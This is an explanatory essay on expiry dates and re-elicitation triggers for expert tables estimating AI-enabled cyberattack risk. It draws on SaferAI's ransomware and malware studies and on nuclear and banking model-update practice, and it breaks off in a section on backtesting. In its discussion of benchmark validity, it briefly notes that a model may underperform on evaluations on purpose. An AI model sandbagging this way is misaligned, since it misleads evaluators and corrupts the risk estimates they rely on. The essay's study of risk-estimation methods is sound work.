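# Expiry dates and re-elicitation triggers for expert tables of AI risk probabilities

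## What an expert risk table contains and how it goes out of date

A risk table lists expert estimates, either probabilities or quantities of harm, with one for each level of measured AI capability. A user can test a new AI model, find the row that matches its score and read off an estimate, such as the chance that a criminal gang with access to the model gets through one stage of a cyberattack. The estimates come from elicitation, a set procedure in which a panel of experts supplies the numbers. Re-elicitation repeats the procedure to replace or revise the old numbers.

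These tables respond to a complaint that AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do and attach precautions to each threshold, but do not estimate harm. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) propose a way to estimate harm from a model's capabilities. They work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, and they borrow from probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which nuclear engineers have long used to model accident sequences and their probabilities. Their main test case is cyberattacks. Similar estimates exist for biology. For example, Luca Righetti and John Halstead have estimated how much more likely certain catastrophes become if AI enables a given share of science undergraduates to make a dangerous pathogen.

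An expert table doesn't change after the experts finish it, but models, attackers and defenders do. The table's validity period is how long people may use it without a new review. A calendar expiry ends that period on a fixed date, and an event trigger ends it when a stated event occurs. Older industries have similar practices. Nuclear operators keep a living PRA (probabilistic risk assessment), a risk model they update to match the plant, and banks practise revalidation, repeatedly checking that a model still does what they use it for. A table is stale, regardless of its age, when well-informed experts would now change its numbers enough to alter a decision.

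### One table, row by row

The simplest published expert risk table has a single column. It comes from *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), which describes a two-hour workshop about one stage of one attack. In the scenario, a cybercrime group has used targeted emails to get into a large American company, and the experts estimated how likely the group was to succeed in developing and deploying malware there.

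The answer depends on how good the group's AI model is, so the researchers defined levels of ability using Cybench, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) of 40 hacking exercises. Each exercise has a first solve time, which is how long the fastest human team took to solve it. The researchers picked five exercises of increasing difficulty and, for each one, asked the experts how likely the group would be to create the malware if that were the hardest task the model could solve. The experts started from a baseline of 25% without AI, which professional forecasters had estimated separately.

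The panel's estimates were 30–35% with the models available at the time and 40–65% with a model that saturates Cybench. The table below gives one illustrative percentage for each of the five rows, chosen to fit the published ranges.

| Hardest Cybench task the model can solve | First solve time | Chance of working malware |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (no AI model) | – | 25% (published baseline) |
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 30% (illustration) |
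| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 35% (illustration) |
| Unbreakable | 123 minutes | 40% (illustration) |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 minutes | 50% (illustration) |
| Frog WAF | 330 minutes | 55% (illustration) |

In SaferAI's later method, "can solve" means that the model succeeds more than 90% of the time on this task and on easier ones, and mostly fails on harder ones. The elicitors also encourage experts to treat the task as a marker of general ability. The expert has to imagine what else a model that can solve Frog WAF could do, because nobody thinks that solving that particular task helps a gang much.

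The full method needs many such columns. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of attack and ran a human panel for one of them, in which a gang of about ten people breaks into a small firm through a vulnerable web application, steals its data, encrypts its machines and demands a ransom. Each uncertain quantity in the model is called a risk factor. Each factor that the experts estimated has an indicator, which is the measurement used to choose the row to read. The indicator is Cybench for some factors and BountyBench for others. BountyBench is a set of 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay outsiders to find them.

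| Risk factor | Value without AI | Indicator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of gangs | 10 | BountyBench |
| Attacks per gang per year | 200 | BountyBench |
| Initial access to the network | 60% | BountyBench |
| Running the attackers' own code | 50% | BountyBench |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | BountyBench |
| Finding the valuable systems | 85% | none |
| Spreading to other machines | 65% | Cybench |
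| Collecting data | 90% | none |
| Keeping contact with the malware | 90% | none |
| Getting the data out | 85% | none |
| Encrypting files and blocking recovery | 80% | Cybench |
| Damage per successful attack | about $0.8 million | Cybench |

Four steps have no indicator because Murray and colleagues did not ask the panel to estimate any factor that already stood at 85% or more. Ten factors remained, because damage is split into recovery cost and ransom, and the victim's decision to pay is a separate factor. Each expert had to estimate every factor at five capability levels, which made 50 estimates. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them, and a written reason. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine took part. They worked alone in the first round, met online for a discussion moderated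 by experienced forecasters, and then worked alone again. The second-round estimates are the final ones. The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, and the experts do not have to agree.

The factors combine by multiplication. A gang must succeed at every step, and each expert gives the chance of a step on the assumption that the previous one worked, so the chance of a complete attack without AI is

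$$0.60 \times 0.50 \times 0.70 \times 0.85 \times 0.65 \times 0.90 \times 0.90 \times 0.85 \times 0.80 \approx 0.064.$$

Yearly harm is then gangs × attacks per gang × chance of success × damage, or 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, which is about $102 million. (The real calculation replaces each number with a probability distribution and draws many random samples. Each sample takes all its factors from a single expert, so a pessimist's high numbers stay together.)

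Because the factors are multiplied together, small drifts compound as the table ages. Suppose four of the factors have each risen by 20% since the panel met. None of those changes looks alarming alone, but the true total is now about twice the one in the table (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07).

### What the method implies about shelf life

SaferAI's model covers one year. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues use that horizon to help justify a static model, one without feedback over time. They also use it to justify favouring historically common attacks over new kinds, which they expect to make up little of the risk in the next 12 months. Nothing in the table automatically becomes false when the year ends, but someone who uses it in its second year can no longer rely on these two arguments for its design and needs others.

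The modellers also hold defences constant, leaving defenders' reactions out of the first version because they expect attackers to take up AI faster than defenders do. They assume that every gang in the scenario has unrestricted access to the model and uses it fully. Every row depends on these assumptions, but the table has no column for them.

SaferAI accepts only unsaturated benchmarks. A benchmark is saturated when leading systems score so near its ceiling that it no longer separates them. The ceiling is the highest score the benchmark can meaningfully give, which may be below 100% if some tasks are faulty. A benchmark that was unsaturated when the panel met can become saturated later, even if the benchmark itself hasn't changed.

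Replacing a table is slow and fairly expensive. The one scenario with human experts took eight weeks and cost about $10,000. SaferAI used simulated experts built on a language model for the other eight scenarios. Eight weeks is therefore a fair first guess at the lead time between deciding to re-elicit and having a usable new table, and it is 15% of a one-year horizon. Running all nine scenarios in sequence at that pace would take 72 weeks, longer than the horizon itself. The method's developers do not yet recommend using the exact numbers for decisions, so anyone who sets a validity period for them is planning for a more mature version.

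### Four ways to go stale

A table fails most obviously when a model outscores its highest row. The malware table above gives 55% for any model that solves Frog WAF, whether the model fails at nearly everything harder or can break into a corporate network unaided. If harm rises with capability, 55% is only a lower bound for the stronger model, and the table cannot show how much higher the true probability is. Adding rows would not help for long, because only four Cybench tasks have longer first solve times than Frog WAF, and leading scores on the benchmark rose from about 20% to about 60% during 2025.

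A table can also go out of date because the link between score and harm has changed. Suppose experts estimate that a model at some capability level gives gangs a 75% chance of gaining initial access, up from 60% without AI. Small firms then start using the same models to find and patch flaws in their own web applications, and the gangs' chance falls back to 60%. The model's score is the same, but the row's estimate is now a quarter too high. While gangs are still learning to use a model, a row that assumes full use also overstates the present harm, even if it is right about the eventual harm.

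Better tools around the model can have the opposite effect. Murray and colleagues compare two tests of Cybench from the time of their pilot. The benchmark's creators found that, without guidance, no model solved a task with a first solve time above 11 minutes. The UK's AI Security Institute ran several of the same models with its own software for planning and running commands, and they solved most tasks with first solve times of up to 32 minutes. This difference doesn't change which row applies in the malware table above, because both limits lie between the 7-minute and 42-minute rows. But if the table had a 20-minute row, anyone relying on the creators' scores could have picked too low a row for a gang with software as good as the Institute's.

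The no-AI baseline also goes out of date. Ransomware economics change a lot from year to year, and Murray and colleagues warn that data more than a year old may not reflect the current situation. They put the recovery cost for a small firm at $0.65 million, based on a 2025 survey by the security company Sophos. The 2024 edition gave $1.5 million for firms of roughly that size. Using the 2024 figure would roughly double the yearly harm in the no-AI row, to about $213 million. The list of steps can go out of date too. The ransomware group Cl0p was once known for stealing and encrypting data but now increasingly just steals it, so the encryption step no longer applies to many of its attacks.

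Updating the baseline with newer data is difficult because the baseline is supposed to describe attackers who get no real help from AI. The modellers defend it partly on the grounds that their statistics are old and mostly predate wide criminal use of AI. Statistics from this year would include AI-assisted attacks. A current baseline is therefore slowly diverging from a no-AI baseline, and whoever updates the table will have to choose between them or estimate the difference.

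Finally, the benchmark may stop measuring the skill. The usually suspected cause is training on the test. If a developer's training data include published solutions to the Cybench tasks, the next model could jump from the second row to the fourth without getting better at attacking an unfamiliar network. Scores can also understate a model's ability, either because evaluators fail to draw out what it can do or because it underperforms on purpose. Murray and colleagues point out in the methodology paper that such an error would lower the risk estimate in every scenario at once. Some links between the benchmark and the risk estimates were weak from the start. The ransomware model ties the size of the ransom to Cybench because some Cybench tasks involve cryptography, but the modelers concede that the two probably have little to do with each other.

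### Forecasts and conditional probabilities

Each entry in an expert risk table is a conditional probability, an estimate of how likely an outcome is if AI reaches a given score. Forecasts of when AI will reach that score are a separate matter. AI has often progressed faster than experts predicted, but errors in those forecasts don't necessarily mean that the risk tables are wrong too.

Write $p_t(s)$ for the probability that the best available model has score $s$ at time $t$, and $h(s)$ for the yearly harm when attackers have a model with that score. Expected harm is

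$$\sum_s p_t(s)\,h(s).$$

Forecasters supply $p_t$, and the risk table supplies $h$. Once someone has tested the model, $p_t$ drops out, because the score is known.

Suppose an expert tells a panel in early 2025 that no model will solve Frog WAF before 2028, and that if one did, the gang would have a 55% chance of producing working malware. A model solves it that autumn. This shows that the forecast was badly wrong, but it doesn't test the 55% estimate. Evidence against that estimate would have to come from gangs, or stand-ins for them in a controlled study, who use such a model and succeed much more or much less often than 55% of the time.

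Such evidence is hard to get. Murray and colleagues note in the methodology paper that capabilities and attack statistics change at the same time, which makes it difficult to attribute a change in attacks to one level of capability. But one of their ransomware models gives a checkable prediction that once AI saturates BountyBench, double-extortion attacks per gang should rise enough for threat-intelligence firms to notice. If BountyBench saturates and no rise appears, that counts against $h$, however accurate the forecasts were.

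Fast progress still affects a table indirectly. The user runs out of rows sooner, and also moves towards the rows that the experts were least sure of. In the ransomware panel, estimates of quantities such as the number of gangs spread out more as the benchmark tasks got harder, although estimates of the step probabilities did not.

The condition "if a model can solve this task" also leaves open when that happens. An expert who thinks such a model is years away may assume that small firms will have had years to prepare, and give a probability of 55% on that basis. If the model arrives in six months, the 55% applies to a situation that never occurred, and the expert's wrong forecast of the date has distorted the conditional probability. An elicitor can mostly fix this by putting a date in the question, and a fixed one-year horizon partly helps too. Without a date, someone has to read the experts'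 written reasons to find out what they assumed.

If forecasts of AI scores have repeatedly been too low, that is good evidence that AI systems will pass the highest score in a table sooner than expected. It is much weaker evidence that the probabilities in the table are wrong, and how much weaker depends on what the experts assumed about when AI systems would reach each score.

### Asking for the total instead

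One critic makes a more basic objection, that nobody should build the table this way at all. He thinks experts should look at everything known about a particular model and estimate the median annual damage directly. In his view, benchmark scores are weak evidence of the likely impact of a model such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and a chain of multiplications leaves out the reactions that could matter most. If attacks pay well, more attackers turn up, and if losses mount, firms spend more on defence and governments may step in. Experts who estimate the total can take these reactions into account.

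SaferAI's researchers reply that the experts in their workshops found narrow questions easier to reason about, and that some older studies of elicitation also favour breaking a question up. With one broad question, each expert may picture a different attack, and the spread of answers mixes real disagreement with misunderstanding. A defender also can't tell from a single total which step to harden. The researchers grant that multiplying the answers together as if the factors were independent may cancel the gain, and they have not yet compared the two approaches. The critic replies with the good point that if experts agree on every step but still disagree about the total, they disagree with the organisers' model, and the consensus on the steps hides this.

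A direct estimate covers one AI model at one date. It reflects the defences in place at the time and does not rely on a baseline that needs refreshing or a benchmark that can saturate, but the next important AI model needs a new estimate. A table built from factors can outlast several AI models, and its owner can replace one factor, such as recovery costs, and leave most of the rest alone. However, replacing values does not change the structure of the risk model, so if it has no path from higher profits to more gangs, updating every column will not add one.

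That makes the direct question most useful as a check on the table. A few experts can answer it when a major model appears, and if their total is far from the table's, the table may be stale even when no single column looks wrong. SaferAI's researchers want to combine the two approaches in roughly this way, using the broad estimate to calibrate the detailed one, but so far they have lacked the experts' time and the money to pay for it.

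## How nuclear regulators keep risk models current

Nuclear engineers treat changing a risk model's values and changing its structure as separate jobs, called maintenance and upgrades. In maintenance, analysts update the probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to match the plant when an operator fits a new pump, rewrites a procedure or gathers a few more years of failure records. An upgrade changes what the model covers or how it works, for example by adding floods or adopting a new way to estimate human error. The American industry's PRA standard calls for peer review of upgrades by analysts from outside the project. Routine maintenance doesn't need this review because it relies on methods that reviewers have already accepted.

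The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets international nuclear safety standards, defines a living assessment as one that analysts keep updated. The definition also requires them to document the model so that a reader can trace every part to plant information or, where none exists, to an assumption. Tracing makes quick maintenance possible because a model's owner who knows that a number came from a particular valve also knows to change that number when someone replaces the valve.

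### From a logged note to a revised model

Any staff member at Borssele, a Dutch nuclear power station, who finds a mismatch between the risk model and the plant can start a change to the model by writing a "modelnote" in a shared database. *A Plant's Perspective on a Full Scope PSA Update* (Roose, Schoonakker and colleagues, 2014) describes this process. (PSA, probabilistic safety assessment, is the European name for PRA.) Since 1995 the model has covered damage to the reactor core, the release of radioactive material and the harm to people nearby.

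Suppose an operator notices that crews now restore cooling during a shutdown using a procedure missing from the model, and writes a note about it. Analysts add the procedure, estimate how often a crew would get it wrong and recalculate the risk. The update is major if the results or the insights from them change significantly, and minor if the results hardly change. For a major update, the analysts must also rewrite all the documentation of results. The only other ground for a major update is a licence application, so the analysts can't be sure which kind of update they have until they have redone the calculation.

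After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Borssele's operator, EPZ, reassessed its safety margins and introduced new emergency procedures for accidents during shutdown. Staff tested these on a simulator while the modellers were reworking the shutdown part of the PRA, and the two projects led to changes in both the procedures and the model.

The log didn't catch everything, though. EPZ had been updating its model regularly for about fifteen years, but the part on radioactive releases had barely changed since the early 1990s. In 2009 the Dutch regulator suspected that it was no longer state of the art and asked the IAEA for a review. Nine experts spent two weeks at the plant in September 2010 and raised 134 issues, of which 29 turned out not to apply and three were of high priority. They found the model fit for its uses, but the regulator still required EPZ to resolve every recommendation. That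 took three consultancies and several person-years, partly because some tasks couldn't start until others were finished. Seven of the same experts returned in April 2013 and listed 32 remaining issues, none of high priority.

Staff write notes about things they see at the plant, such as a missing procedure. They are much less likely to write one because a method is outdated, and that part of the model was reviewed only because the regulator was suspicious. This is the best argument in the Borssele case for some review that doesn't depend on anyone noticing a change.

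Roose and colleagues also warn that a PRA tends to become more conservative each time a subject gets a major update. For example, the old model gave some credit for repairing failed equipment, but the new method gave none. The analysts restored the credit in one scenario, a shared failure of the power supplies to the reactor protection system, after confirming that spare parts were available and interviewing maintenance staff. Expert panels could drift the same way. If each new panel adds a small safety margin, successive tables will show rising risk even if the risk has not changed.

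Updating the model doesn't update the tools built from it. Borssele's operations staff plan maintenance with a program called Safety Monitor, which runs on a simplified version of the PRA. They get two days of training, and Roose and colleagues report that they treat the changes in core damage risk the program calculates as indisputable. When the reviewers returned in 2013, EPZ had revised the main model but not Safety Monitor. Other things are derived from an AI risk table too, such as a company's capability threshold or an insurer's price, and someone has to keep track of them.

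### American rules in 2026

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets its main interval for updating risk models in 10 CFR 50.71(h). The rule applies to plants with a combined licence, which covers both construction and operation; most American reactors have older licences and fall outside it. The licence holder must have a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) by the time it first loads fuel, maintain it, and upgrade it every four years until the plant permanently closes. Each upgrade must cover the accident causes and operating modes in the PRA standards that the NRC had endorsed by one year before the upgrade is due. The one-year gap gives analysts fixed requirements to work to. If the holder applies to renew its licence, it must extend the PRA to all accident causes and operating modes, even if the next four-year upgrade is not yet due.

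The NRC's staff have considered dropping the four-year cycle. Under the alternative in the NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1395* (2022), which was not an official position, operators would have had to finish an upgrade within five years of first loading fuel or of the NRC's endorsement of a new standard. Because these events would have triggered upgrades instead of the calendar, operators would have been spared an upgrade when the standards had not changed, but upgrades would have depended on how promptly standards committees and the NRC did their work.

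The four-year rule was still in force in July 2026. On 1 July, the NRC (2026) announced a proposal to broadly rewrite its licensing rules. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would keep the four-year cycle and change only one other paragraph of 10 CFR 50.71, on companies that manufacture reactors. According to Power Magazine, the NRC's chairman aims to have the commissioners review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

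Newer reactor designs can follow a different rulebook, Part 53, which the NRC finalised in March 2026, as reported in Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). Its section on PRAs, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Analysis requirements* (10 CFR 53.450), requires operators to maintain the model at least every five years, taking in modifications, procedure changes and performance data. They must also upgrade it in line with methods the NRC has accepted, but no fixed interval applies to upgrades. The older rule instead sets its deadline for upgrades. Borssele's experience favours that approach, since the staff there kept up with changes to the plant fairly well but fell behind on methods.

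Operators must also update the plant's safety analysis report, which describes the plant and the case for its safety. Under 10 CFR 50.71, they must do this either every year or within six months of each refuelling shutdown, with no more than 24 months between updates. The 24-month limit means that a late shutdown cannot delay an update indefinitely. Each update must cover all changes up to a date no more than six months before filing, so operators cannot meet the deadline with outdated information.

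The longest common interval is ten years, which is about how often the IAEA recommends a periodic safety review of the whole plant. The review compares the plant with current standards as well as with its original design. Reviews of the Borssele plant led to refits in 1997 and 2006, which the analysts then added to the PRA.

### Deciding whether to replace an expert study

Most of the numbers in a plant's PRA are failure rates, which come from counting failures. Earthquake hazard estimates are closer to those in an AI risk table, because strong earthquakes at any one site are too rare to count and experts have to judge how often they will happen. In the 1980s, two large studies of the central and eastern United States differed significantly, both in individual experts' estimates and in the average results. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) then set out how to run such studies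 at four levels of increasing complexity and cost. The current guidance is the NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies*, published in October 2018.

Nuclear regulatory guidance treats each hazard study as a record of what experts knew at the time. New data, models or methods can prompt a check, as can the passage of time. The check starts with a small study at Level 1, the simplest level, which applies current information to the same site and has its own peer reviewers. The analysts then ask whether data, models or methods have changed since the old study, and whether those changes affect the inputs or the average calculated hazard. They compare the new hazard with what the plant was designed to withstand, and the resulting risk with the safety targets. They also ask whether the reasons for the old number have changed, even if the number has not.

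This last question matters for AI risk tables. Suppose a panel gave a 55% chance of working malware because it expected capable models and weak defences, and a new panel gives 55% because both models and defences are better than expected. An owner who compares only the numbers will miss that the reasons have changed and that the next change in defences will affect the estimate differently.

After the comparison, the NRC's guidance offers five outcomes.

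| Outcome | When it applies | How to do it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replace | Many parts need changing, or the effect on the hazard and its justification is large | New study at Level 3 or 4 |
| Revise | New information affects only some parts, such as the catalogue of past earthquakes | Level 2 if the changes are few and minor, otherwise Level 3 |
| Refine | A regional study needs details of one particular site | Level 2 or 3 |
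| Correct | The documentation contains a nontechnical error | Fix it and record the fix |
| No update | The old study still represents the range of defensible views | Keep using it |

Analysts can revise only the affected parts of a risk model, as long as they consider how changing one part affects the others. People re-eliciting a risk table must also choose whether to replace part of it or all of it.

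The guidance has no numerical test of whether a change is significant, and the NRC concedes that there are no explicit rules. It relies on expert judgment and thorough documentation, with the small study as a common starting point. An owner who doesn't want to pay for a new study could therefore decide that nothing important has changed.

The NRC's proposed licensing rule sets a numerical threshold for changes to the computer models that predict how hot the fuel gets when a reactor loses cooling water. For common fuel types and smaller pipe breaks, a change or error is significant if it moves the predicted peak temperature by more than 50 °F. Smaller changes also count as significant once their absolute sizes add up to more than 50 °F. For example, corrections of +30, −25 and +10 °F would move the prediction by only 15 °F, but they would be significant because their absolute sizes add up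 to 65 °F. If a change takes the prediction past a safety limit, the operator must act immediately to get back within the limit and must send the NRC a report with a schedule for reanalysis within 60 days.

A table's owner could count changes the same way. A factor that rises by ten points in one revision and falls by ten in the next is back where it started, but it hasn't been stable, and the next user should know that. The threshold would have to come from the decision the table supports, as the safety limit does here.

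The US Department of Energy (DOE) sets a stricter schedule than the SSHAC guidance. Its nuclear sites must review their assessments of earthquakes and other natural hazards at least every ten years, though they may keep the old assessment. Idaho National Laboratory has developed a review method whose requirements vary by facility category, so they depend on how much is at stake. Similarly, an AI risk table that supports a decision to release a model would deserve a more thorough review than one in a background briefing.

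### Volcanoes and pipes

The US Department of Energy (DOE) once had to re-elicit a hazard estimate itself. It planned to bury the country's nuclear waste under Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and in 1996 a panel of ten earth scientists estimated the annual probability that rising magma would cut through the repository. Their average was about 1.5 in 100 million. Federal rules let the DOE ignore events with a probability below 1 in 100 million, and the estimate was just above that limit, so the safety analysis had to include volcanoes.

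Airborne magnetic surveys later detected buried features that might have been old volcanoes unknown to the panel. This was effectively an event trigger, because the experts had based their estimates partly on the number of past eruptions. The DOE commissioned a more detailed survey, drilled into several of the features and convened experts again. The 2008 update put the average at roughly 3 in 100 million, about twice the old figure.

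Both averages are above the cut-off, so the DOE had to include volcanoes either way. For that decision, the 1996 estimate was not out of date, even though the average had doubled. The change was also small compared with the uncertainty the first panel had stated, which spanned about two orders of magnitude. If the first average had been 0.8 in 100 million, the same doubling would have moved it above the cut-off. Whoever decides how soon to revisit a table should therefore check how far each estimate is from the point where it would change a decision.

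When a new study changes a risk estimate, part of the change may come from the procedure rather than the evidence. The NRC notes that the process followed in a hazard study can significantly affect its results, and the earthquake studies of the 1980s support this. A second panel has different members and often a better method. If its numbers differ from the first panel's, readers can't tell how much of the difference reflects a change in the world unless some experts answer the old questions again or explain why their estimates changed.

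For NUREG-1829, a report the NRC published in 2008, twelve experts estimated how often pipe breaks of various sizes would occur in reactor cooling systems. Large breaks are so rare that their frequency can't be estimated from operating records alone. The panel gave frequencies for plants after 25 years of operation, roughly the average at the time, and after 40 and 60 years, when original and renewed licences end. Analysts can use the later figures for older plants without reconvening the panel.

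An AI panel could similarly estimate each factor for six months ahead and for eighteen, instead of for a single date. This would help with gradual changes that the experts can foresee, such as small firms taking up automated patching. However, pipes age by corrosion and fatigue, which engineers have studied for decades, and the pipe experts expected fairly little change between 25 and 40 years. An expert asked about AI-assisted crime in eighteen months has much less to go on, so the eighteen-month estimates might be little more than guesses about the pace of AI.

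Even for pipes, the NRC proposes to supplement a forecast of ageing with inspections. The panel's results helped it choose a "transition break size" when it first drafted a rule on cooling accidents in the 2000s, and the 2026 proposal uses the same idea. For breaks above that size, the analysis of core cooling can use less pessimistic assumptions, such as that power from the grid stays on. In return, operators would have to inspect their pipes, judge whether any new deterioration affects the transition size, and report to the NRC within 120 days of the end of the shutdown.

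### How much of this suits AI risk tables

A nuclear plant changes slowly, and mostly because its operator decides to change it. The operator documents each modification, so the people who maintain the PRA can learn of it before it takes effect. The owner of an AI risk table controls neither the AI models nor the attackers. It learns about new models when developers announce them, and about new criminal methods late or not at all. A short change log probably means that little has changed at Borssele, but for an AI table it may only mean that nobody was looking. The table's owner therefore needs someone whose job is to look for changes, and should be more reluctant than a plant operator to extend the validity period because few changes were logged. Banks are closer to the table owner's situation, since they revalidate models of borrowers whose behaviour they don't control.

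Plants also produce data that analysts can use to update failure rates without convening experts. Pumps, for example, fail often enough to count. In the ransomware model of Murray and colleagues, some of the no-AI values can be updated from data too, such as recovery costs, which a new survey can replace. Nobody has such counts for the rows with AI, so most of an AI table can usually change only when experts revise it, which is slower and more expensive.

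The update intervals are the part of nuclear practice least worth copying, because four, five and ten years suit equipment that runs for decades. SaferAI's table covers one year. If it were kept for four years, like a reactor's probabilistic risk assessment, it would be used for three years beyond the period it covers.

The division of labour between maintenance and upgrades transfers much better. Adding a new ransom survey to the table is maintenance, and one analyst could do it in an afternoon. Adding rows above Frog WAF, replacing Cybench or letting the number of gangs grow when attacks are profitable is an upgrade, and outsiders should review it. If the owner calls every change an "update", it can refresh survey figures for years and truthfully report that the table is up to date while the structure ages, much as Borssele's release model did.

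Tracing can also be used for AI risk tables, and the experts' written reasons already supply most of the information needed. If one expert wrote that small firms take a month to patch a known flaw, the table's owner can link that entry to data on patching times and flag the entry when those times drop to a week. The log would then show which columns are in doubt, and perhaps only one or two would need new estimates.

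Peer review is useful mainly because an expert panel answers only the questions it is given. Nine experts can agree on every step of an attack that criminals have stopped using. Outside reviewers are better placed to ask whether the steps are still right, especially if they join early. SSHAC reviewers follow a study throughout, comment after each workshop and write a final letter on whether the team followed the process and captured the range of defensible views. At Borssele, EPZ asked for reviewers from different specialities and countries, and on the return visit they could check whether their advice had led to changes.

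The earthquake guidance also requires analysts to settle in advance how rare an event the study must cover, because the NRC does not accept extrapolation of the finished hazard curve to still rarer events. Extending the calculation is easier during the study than afterwards. The same reasoning applies to the top row of an AI table. The elicitors should set that row well above the best current score while the experts are still together, and when a model passes it anyway, the table's owner shouldn't extrapolate by eye to higher scores.

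## How bank supervisors decide when a model must be checked again

Banks use models to estimate how many borrowers will default, how much a trading desk could lose in a day, and how much capital (the bank's own money, which absorbs losses) to hold. Unlike the owner of an AI risk table, a bank soon finds out how most of its predictions turned out, and supervisors base much of their checking on these outcomes.

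The terms below come from *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, issued by the Federal Reserve (the American central bank) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Validation is the set of checks on whether a model performs as expected and suits its use. It includes a design review, in which people who didn't build the model examine its assumptions, data and judgements. Ongoing monitoring checks for changes in products, clients or markets that the model doesn't reflect, and continues for as long as the model is in use. Outcomes analysis compares the model's predictions with what happened.

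Suppose a model predicts that 2% of a bank's small-business borrowers will default this year. Validators might object that its builders used data only from good years. Monitoring might show that the bank has begun lending to restaurants, which barely appear in the data. Outcomes analysis might show that 3% of borrowers defaulted. Monitoring gives an earlier warning than outcomes analysis, because a bank knows whom it lends to long before anyone defaults.

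The owner of an AI risk table can run the same kinds of checks without convening a new panel, so can run them much more often than a re-elicitation.

### The end of the yearly review in the United States

SR 11-7 called on banks to review every model at least once a year, but the review could simply confirm earlier validation work. Reviewers had to decide whether the model was working as intended and whether the existing validation was sufficient. For full validation, the Federal Reserve and OCC recommended "some fixed interval" but didn't say how long. They also wanted each bank's inventory of models to include how long each model should remain valid.

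On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced this guidance. The new covering letter, SR 26-2, is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), and the principles are in the attached *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

The new guidance does not require a yearly review or set any other fixed interval. How often a bank validates a model depends on the model's purpose and method, how often and how much it changes, the limits of the data and other practical constraints. How often the bank produces monitoring reports depends on the nature of the model, the arrival of new data or methods, and materiality.

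A model's materiality depends on its exposure, meaning how much business relies on its output, and its purpose, such as meeting a regulatory requirement. If a model is immaterial, a bank may just list it, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material. The owner of an AI risk table should also watch for such conditions, because a table made for a briefing becomes material when someone uses it to decide whether to release an AI model.

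The Federal Reserve and its partners describe triggers only in general terms. Monitoring covers changes in clients, activities and markets as well as model performance. They say a bank should consider adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding a model when its performance deviates meaningfully from expectations, or when errors persistently exceed thresholds the bank has set. A bank with loose thresholds could therefore go years without reaching a trigger.

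The guidance is also not enforceable. The agencies say they won't criticise a bank for failing to follow it, though they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces material such as text, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, because the agencies consider them novel and rapidly evolving. Banks must use their general risk practices to choose controls for these systems. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, mentions a plan to request information about banks' use of such AI. The exclusion applies to AI models as tools, so it wouldn't cover a human panel's table about AI risk. It is less clear whether it would cover SaferAI's tables from simulated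 experts, since a language model produced the numbers.

The definition of a model has narrowed too. The 2011 definition explicitly covered methods that rely on expert judgement, as long as the output was a number. The 2026 definition excludes simple arithmetic, such as spreadsheet calculations. Someone who multiplies a dozen expert estimates in a spreadsheet might therefore have no "model" to validate, however important the result. The agencies still recommend outcomes analysis to evaluate expert judgement in models that depend on it.

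The agencies attribute the change to supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling, and they want the effort to match the risk. They give no evidence on how often yearly reviews caught failing models, so their decision is a weak argument against calendar expiry. It also suits banks better than AI tables, because most bank models keep producing predictions that staff can check. An AI table can go a whole year without a usable result, and a fixed date may be the only thing that prompts anyone to review it.

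### Britain and the European Union

British supervisors expect banks to revalidate their models regularly but let each bank choose the interval. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, sets out its expectations in SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023). The principles apply to banks with permission to calculate capital requirements using their own models. Each bank sorts its models into tiers by materiality and complexity, and the tier determines how often staff monitor and independently revalidate a model. The bank's model inventory records the date of each model's last validation and how often future ones are due.

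The PRA is more specific about triggers than the American agencies. Developers outline the monitoring tests before a model enters use, and the bank's policies must set performance thresholds and criteria for deciding whether a breach calls for recalibration or redevelopment. If a significant breach has happened or is likely, the bank should consider restricting the model's use, such as by banning it for certain purposes. Exceptions that let staff use an unapproved or failing model should be temporary. Banks also record each model's operating boundaries, meaning the range of data behind its estimates, and treat use outside that range as riskier. The Frog WAF row is such a boundary for the malware table.

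While a bank waits for a better model, it can correct the old one's output by hand. The PRA expects the bank to report results with and without the correction and to decide in advance when to reduce or remove it. If staff keep making the same correction, the model's design may be at fault. The owner of an AI risk table could also correct a probability by hand during the eight weeks or so that a new panel takes, perhaps by printing a corrected 65% next to the old panel's 55%, with the reason and an end date.

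The European Union's Capital Requirements Regulation requires banks that use their own estimates of credit risk to review them when new information comes to light, and at least once a year. This combines an event trigger with a calendar limit, so a bank that misses new information must still review its estimates within the year.

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, recommends the same yearly minimum for models that a bank buys from outside. Its *Credit risk* (2026) explains that buyers often can't see how the vendor built the model, so they have to test it on their own loans. Most users of a published AI risk table are in a similar position. They didn't choose the experts or run the discussion, and their attackers and defences may differ from those in the scenario.

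### A trigger with known error rates

Bank supervisors also have an event trigger whose false-alarm rate anyone can calculate. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) introduced it for models of trading losses. Backtesting means checking a model's predictions against later results.

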